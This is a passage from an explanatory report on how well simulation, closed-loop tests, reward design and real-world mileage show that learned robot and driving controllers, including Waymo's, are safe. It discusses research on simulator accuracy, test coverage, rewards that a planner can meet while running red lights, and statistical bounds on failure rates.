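*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations between simulated and real scores on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in the generated world. The 20 starting arrangements for each task came from the range that the world model had trained on, where the model should be most accurate.

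*PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models' predictions with results from another simulator, so its findings are not evidence about real robots. One world model ranked eight policies in the same order as the simulator and predicted every success rate to within seven points. A rival world model underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, which is especially unhelpful because developers mostly want to find the strongest policy.

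Many of these comparisons used policies that had learned by imitation from real demonstrations, so their results may not apply to reinforcement learning (RL). A policy trained by RL can exploit errors in its simulator, so its score in that same simulator will probably predict real performance less well than an imitation policy's score would. Developers should at least test it in a different simulator.

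### When the test covers too little

An accurate simulator can still give a misleading score if it tests the wrong situations. Google's waste-sorting robots struggled in busy offices partly for this reason. Loon's controller scored higher in the easy winds over the Pacific than in the public balloon benchmark.

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, examined ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In six of them, the object that the robot had to pick up was in the same place in all 50 standard tests. In the other four, its position varied by no more than 1.9 cm. Every test position was within 5 mm of one in the training demonstrations.

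The team moved the object by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the positions where a separate model usually succeeded, which showed that the task was still possible. X-VLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had almost identical standard scores, but very different scores elsewhere:

| Model | Standard positions | Moved object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |

Extra training could cause the same problem. On one task, fine-tuning π0.5 left its success rate at 100% with objects in their standard positions but cut it from 93.3% to 34.7% when the objects were moved.

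Even the settings used to run a model can change its score. By default, π0.5 carried out 50 actions, or 2.5 seconds of movement, before using a new camera image. When Ide and colleagues reduced this to ten actions without changing the neural network, its success rate rose from 85.7% to 98.2% with objects in the standard positions and from 40.2% to 89.5% with moved objects. More frequent observations let the model correct errors before they grew.

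All of these tests took place in simulation, so they don't measure how either model would perform on a real robot. They do show that even an accurate score of 98% can be a poor predictor of how a model performs when the object is moved 8 cm to the left.

### How small errors grow in a car

Errors also build up when a car acts on its own plans. Suppose a person drives at a steady 10 metres per second, and a learned planner makes a new plan every half second. Each plan starts 0.5 metres per second faster than the car's current speed.

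An open-loop test returns the planner to the human driver's speed and position before every plan, so the error stays at 0.5 metres per second. In a closed loop, each plan starts from the speed that the previous one produced:

| Time | Excess speed, open loop | Excess speed, closed loop | Extra distance, closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m |
| 1 s | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.75 m |
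| 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 2 m/s | 2.5 m |
| 4 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 m/s | 9 m |

After four seconds, the car is 9 metres ahead of where the human driver would have been. That is far enough to hit a vehicle that the human would have followed at a safe distance. A real planner might brake as the gap shrinks, but the open-loop test does not show whether it would.

### Moving driving models to a different car

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found an error of this kind in a released driving model. The team, from Toyota and the University of North Texas, wanted to use publicly available models on a vehicle with different cameras in a new city. They recorded a 51-minute human drive through 13.2 km of downtown streets and set aside part of the route for testing.

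The team first scored 14 released planners in open loop, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The planners scored between 0.646 and 0.782, while the human driver scored 0.913. A rule-based planner scored 0.880, but its task was probably easier because it takes object positions as input instead of camera images. The most common failure was planning to drive into a stopped car ahead when a queue began to move.

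Detecting vehicles was also a problem. One released detector scored only 0.041 on the new five-camera set-up, where 1 is perfect. The car that collected its training images had lower cameras with a narrower view, and took images every half second instead of every tenth of a second. With the more frequent images, another detector estimated a median speed of 0.41 metres per second for parked vehicles.

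The team corrected for the cameras' view, height and timing without retraining the detector, and the detector's score rose to 0.420. This score comes from real recorded footage, so it is good evidence that the corrections worked on real images. But a higher detector score did not always mean better driving. In closed-loop tests on recorded scenes, the corrections raised this detector's score from 0.029 to 0.450 and a rule-based planner's success rate from 71.4% to 79.9%. The planner also succeeded 79.9% of the time with a different detector that scored 0.346.

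### Why rewarding single trajectories failed

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve SimWAM, a released planner that works from a front camera. They trained it to imitate the recorded human driving and compared several ways of adding RL:

| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
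| Imitation, then RL on single trajectories | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then RL with an updated car state | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Imitation, then RL in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |

The version with the best open-loop score drove the worst. Its reward was based on each planned trajectory as a whole, but the car followed only about the first half second before planning again. Errors in that short segment barely changed the reward. When the team made the first segment of 300 recorded human trajectories 1 metre per second faster, the average score changed by less than 0.001.

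The planner had such an error. The first segment of its plan was faster than the car's current speed by 0.18 metres per second in the released version, 0.64 after imitation and 0.70 after RL on single trajectories. The car repeated the error with every new plan, as in the example above.

The successful method updated the car's speed and position between plans, after the car had followed the first segment, and the planner had to continue from there. The camera images still came from the original human drive. This is slightly unrealistic, because the car may no longer be where the camera was, but the view changes little over a few seconds.

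The reward then depended on the driving that resulted from several plans in a row. It could also be cut by up to half if the first change in speed differed too much from what human drivers did in similar situations. Most of the improvement came from scoring the resulting driving, which raised success to 94.4% even without the human comparison. With both parts, the speed error fell to −0.07 metres per second.

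Keeping the recorded images also saved a lot of computing. A practice run took 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when a world model generated new video. The world-model method had slightly fewer collisions but did no better overall.

### What the 95.2% measures

The 78.1% and the 95.2% both come from 90 four-second events in which the planner drove through video generated by a world model, not from a road test. The team chose half of the events because the released planner had failed on them in open loop, so the figures don't estimate performance in ordinary traffic. On the road, a 95.2% success rate over four-second events would mean a failure about every 80 seconds.

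The comparison between the methods is still fairly convincing. Zhu and colleagues trained each RL method three times, so each made 270 attempts at the 90 events. RL on single trajectories failed about 59 times, compared with 13 for the method that updated the car's state.

They also checked the simulation. The recorded human driving completed all 90 events without a failure. The planner made the same decision to go or stop 99% of the time when it received the simulator's version of a real frame instead of the frame itself. These checks suggest that the generated images were not causing the failures, but they are weaker evidence about what happens after the car leaves the human driver's path.

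The other road users were less realistic. Unlike the traffic in Waymo's simulator, they followed their recorded movements whatever the car did. The team counted only at-fault collisions, which should exclude many cases where a recorded car rear-ends the tested one. It did not measure how much the lack of reactions changed the results.

RL on single trajectories does not always make driving worse. When the team repeated the experiment with NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark, RL on single trajectories raised closed-loop success from 88.3% to 89.6%. Updating the car's state raised it to 90.9%, a much smaller advantage over single trajectories than on the team's own recording. The size of the problem evidently depends on the data and on how the first stage of training went.

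The open-loop score was nevertheless a poor guide to individual events on the team's recording. Zhu and colleagues compared the released planner with two versions trained on trajectory rewards. When one planner succeeded and the other failed, the successful one had the better open-loop score less than half the time. It had the better score in about 70% of these cases when the score was based on the updated car state. A developer could therefore get a much better test from the same recording without building a full simulator.

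### A planner that can run a red light

A closed-loop test cannot reveal a mistake that its score ignores. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, describe a planner that a team at the South Korean university KAIST built for a simulated driving competition. It chooses from 8,192 stored trajectories, filters out those likely to hit something or leave the road, and follows the one with the highest score. The final score is

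NC × DAC × EP + 0.02 × I

NC is the predicted score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC is the score for staying on the drivable area, EP measures progress, and I measures similarity to human driving. All four range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the car approaches a red light at an empty junction:

| Trajectory | NC | DAC | EP | I | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the light | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 |
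| Drive through | 0.95 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

The planner drives through the red light. Human drivers would almost always stop, but similarity to them has too little weight to change the result. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the planner can run a red light, and explain that its training labels did not include the state of the traffic lights.

The team also used RL in a closed-loop simulator, but the reward had the same gap. At each step, it was

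r = RC × LD − Cor − T

RC is route completion, and LD measures how well the car keeps to its path. Cor penalises straying 1 to 4 metres to the side. T is 1 if the car crashes, leaves the road or crosses a boundary, any of which also ends the attempt. More training with this reward would not teach the car to stop at a red light unless running it tended to cause a crash.

Adding traffic lights to the labels and the reward would fix this case, but someone has to think of every such rule. Zhu and colleagues had to extend an existing driving score to cover stop signs, pedestrians on crossings and people directing traffic. If developers train and test a planner with the same incomplete list of rules, it can run every red light on an empty road and still get a perfect score.

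## How much real operation does it take to show that a learned controller is safe?

Real operation can expose mistakes that nobody thought to test for in simulation. But serious failures are rare, so a machine may have to run for a very long time before a clean record is good evidence that it is safe.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

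(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It also works for hours or miles, as long as failures are rare.

| Record without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 900 robot trials | 1 in 300 trials |
| 3,000 balloon hours | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 275 million miles of driving | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

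A robot with 900 faultless trials could still fail once a day if it made 300 attempts a day. Its true failure rate may be far lower, but the trial record alone can't show that. The 1,000 successes in the RL-100 project give a similar upper bound on the failure rate, but they cover eight tasks. For a single task and policy with 50 straight successes, the bound is about 6%.

The balloon example is hypothetical. Loon's Pacific trial lasted nearly 3,000 hours, but the published comparison measured coverage and power use, not failures. If each balloon failed once per 1,000 flight hours on average, a fleet of 90 would have about two failures a day.

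### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, made this calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet has to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

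The required distance rises to 435 million miles after one death and 578 million after two, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and 6.30 respectively.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, a fleet would have to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are more common than deaths, so an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles.

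Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish a car's death rate before its release, and this is still true for a new company. If a company drove California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without an injury, the upper bound on its injury rate would be 60 per million miles, about 78 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

### When the assumptions fail

Repeated trials often provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose the 900 robot trials used each of 20 starting arrangements 45 times, and success depended entirely on the arrangement. The 900 trials would then count as only 20 independent trials, and up to 14% of possible arrangements could still cause a failure.

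Cars that run the same software can also fail together. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections after the traffic lights went out. Millions of ordinary miles had provided little evidence about how the fleet would behave in a blackout.

A machine's safety record also applies only to the conditions it operated in. Suppose a company expands to a snowy city, 5% of its new mileage is in snow, and its cars crash 20 times as often in snow. The overall crash rate almost doubles, although the cars drive as well as before on dry roads.

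Software updates are a harder problem because they change the controller itself. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates. Waymo replied that it tests every major update with real driving and simulation. On its safety data page, Waymo adds that vehicle safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology, and that splitting the data makes differences harder to detect.

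Discarding all earlier operating data after every update would be too strict, since most of the system stays the same. But pooling data across versions can hide a new fault. Waymo's problem with school buses began with one software release, and a crash rate averaged over several years would barely have changed even if that fault had caused a few collisions.

Resetting the count for each new version is more practical for serious injuries than for deaths. At the roughly 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in June 2026, one version would need about 16 months without a death to reach 275 million miles. Serious-injury crashes are more frequent, at about 0.21 per million miles for the human drivers in Waymo's comparison. If a new version drove 14 million miles without such a crash, which would take less than four weeks, Waymo could show that its rate was lower than the human one. Waymo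 could therefore publish useful results for individual versions, at least on injuries.

### Waymo's crash record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault:

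| Outcome | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from the counts by treating the human rate as exact. They cover only chance variation, not errors in the human baseline.

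The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. These are the main types of injury crash:

| Injury crashes | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

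Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car that drives well can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

### How Waymo built the human baseline

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano describes how filtering by vehicle type, road type and location makes the comparison fairer. The baseline covers passenger vehicles in the same areas and excludes freeways.

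Waymo then weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in both. Their city average is four. If a robotaxi does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair human rate to compare it with is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2.

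Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, estimated at 32% of the total, which raises that rate by nearly half. Without this correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The human baselines for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage in those comparisons look smaller than it is.

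The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can adjust for location but not for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night.

### An independent check

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by car insurers, handled the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and cars with safety drivers, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They put the share at only 22%, even with doubtful cases included.

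Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Other vehicles ran into them 40% less often, though chance could explain that difference.

The judgements were subjective, but the study is valuable because it doesn't rely on Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. It does use Waymo's mileage figures and the crash reports that companies must file with regulators.

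The choice of baseline still matters a great deal. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a baseline of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the whole urban area, without correcting for unreported injuries or for the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% below the baseline in the company's figures and 76% below it in the independent study. The 76% figure is based on only about five Waymo crashes.

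### Criticisms and replies

Robotaxis drive many miles without a passenger, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. About half the Waymo cars in the crashes covered by the independent study were empty. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. Since crashes that deployed an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the improvement.

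Henry Liu, director of the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis, and that Waymo controls which information it shares. He also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on slower city streets. Waymo pointed to the crash and location data it publishes for outsiders to download. The independent study has since addressed part of Liu's first objection. Excluding freeways from the human baseline partly addresses the second, but also means the results don't apply to freeways.

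Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that safety claims should include information about the people who support the cars. Waymo replied that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and found it followed industry best practice. An audit of working methods doesn't show how often the cars need help, which Waymo has refused to disclose.

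Crash counts also miss dangerous behaviour that does not injure anyone. Waymo's school-bus violations led to a recall, but they did not add to the counts because they caused no collisions.

Waymo's figures also include crashes its cars could not have prevented. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag during six months of 2025, and found that a large majority were clearly not Waymo's fault. Human drivers are often not at fault in their crashes either, so the fairest comparison counts every crash for both groups, as Waymo does.

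### How many people have died?

Waymo counts deaths among serious injuries but does not list them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. According to Zipper, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles by January 2026 and were not directly responsible for either. In the first, in San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. A passenger in another car died. The law firm Reyes Law counts three fatal crashes through August 2026 and says their causes remain unproven.

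Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that two deaths in 127 million miles is a higher rate than the national average of about one in 80 million. But two deaths are very weak evidence. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be far below the national average or several times higher.

The comparison also mixes a count of deaths with a count of vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, national statistics record one death, but both cars were involved in a fatal crash. The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. Human-driven vehicles in their study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles,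 slightly more than the actual two.

If Waymo had driven about 300 million miles by the end of August, the expected number would be 6.6, while Reyes Law counts three. That is encouraging, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three or fewer about one time in ten. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, though the fleet's growth should make it sooner.

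### A virtual human driver

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a driverless car "safe". Waymo agrees that its crash comparison does not determine what counts as safe enough, which it says it decides through its safety process before each release.

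Part of that process compares the car with a model of a good driver. An earlier model, NIEON, predicts when a sober driver who is watching the road would react to a threat. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a more complete version, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with the Dutch university TU Delft.

ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimize surprising events. Suppose a car is waiting at a side road. ReD at first predicts that the car will stay there, but this prediction becomes less accurate as the car edges forward. ReD then revises its estimate of what the other driver intends and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It can also slow down before there is an emergency.

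Waymo can put ReD and its own software in the same simulated conflict and compare the results. No one has to score the results by hand, so the company can repeat the comparison across thousands of situations, including some that rarely occur on the road. The research code is available for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the model.

The comparison depends on how well ReD represents a good driver. ReD is also about avoiding collisions, so the comparison would not reveal that a car misreads a police officer's signals on an empty street. Waymo's announcement does not include its software's score against ReD.

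### What did RL contribute?

Waymo's record is good evidence that its service, as it operated in those cities, had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That result is due to the whole system, including its onboard checks, operating limits and remote staff. Waymo says its maps are especially helpful in poor visibility and its radar can detect objects through heavy rain and fog.

Some of the advantage would come with almost any automated driver, even one running entirely on hand-written rules, because it would never be drunk or tired. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%.

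A car's driving record reflects both the learned policy and the checks around it, so it can't show how safe the policy is on its own. Suppose one policy proposes ten dangerous manoeuvres per million miles and the validation layer stops nine of them. Another proposes only two, but they are harder to detect and the layer stops one. Both cars carry out one dangerous manoeuvre per million miles, although the second policy makes a fifth as many mistakes.

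To measure RL's contribution, Waymo would have to train two versions of its driver that differ only in the RL stage. Both should start from the same model and human examples, and the version without RL should get an equal amount of extra imitation training. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra training rather than from RL. Waymo could then run both versions in simulation, with and without the validation layer, to see whether the layer hides a difference between them.

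If both versions were safe enough for the road, Waymo could assign them to cars at random, in the same cities and weeks, with the same sensors, checks and remote staff. The staff should not know which version a car was running. The BCOOLER and Loon trials made similar side-by-side comparisons.

For cars, the comparison could take years. Waymo has about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the version without RL had 25% more, each version would have to drive about 330 million miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence. At 4 million miles a week between them, that would take more than three years, and both versions would have to stay unchanged throughout. If removing RL doubled the crash rate, 14 weeks would be enough, but Waymo could hardly justify putting such a car on the road.

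Waymo could get an earlier answer by counting events that happen more often than crashes. For each version, it could track how often the validation layer blocks a plan, the car brakes hard or the car requests remote help. These are imperfect measures of safety, since a car that never requests help may be overconfident. Waymo would also need to check that they predict crashes before using them to judge what RL had contributed.
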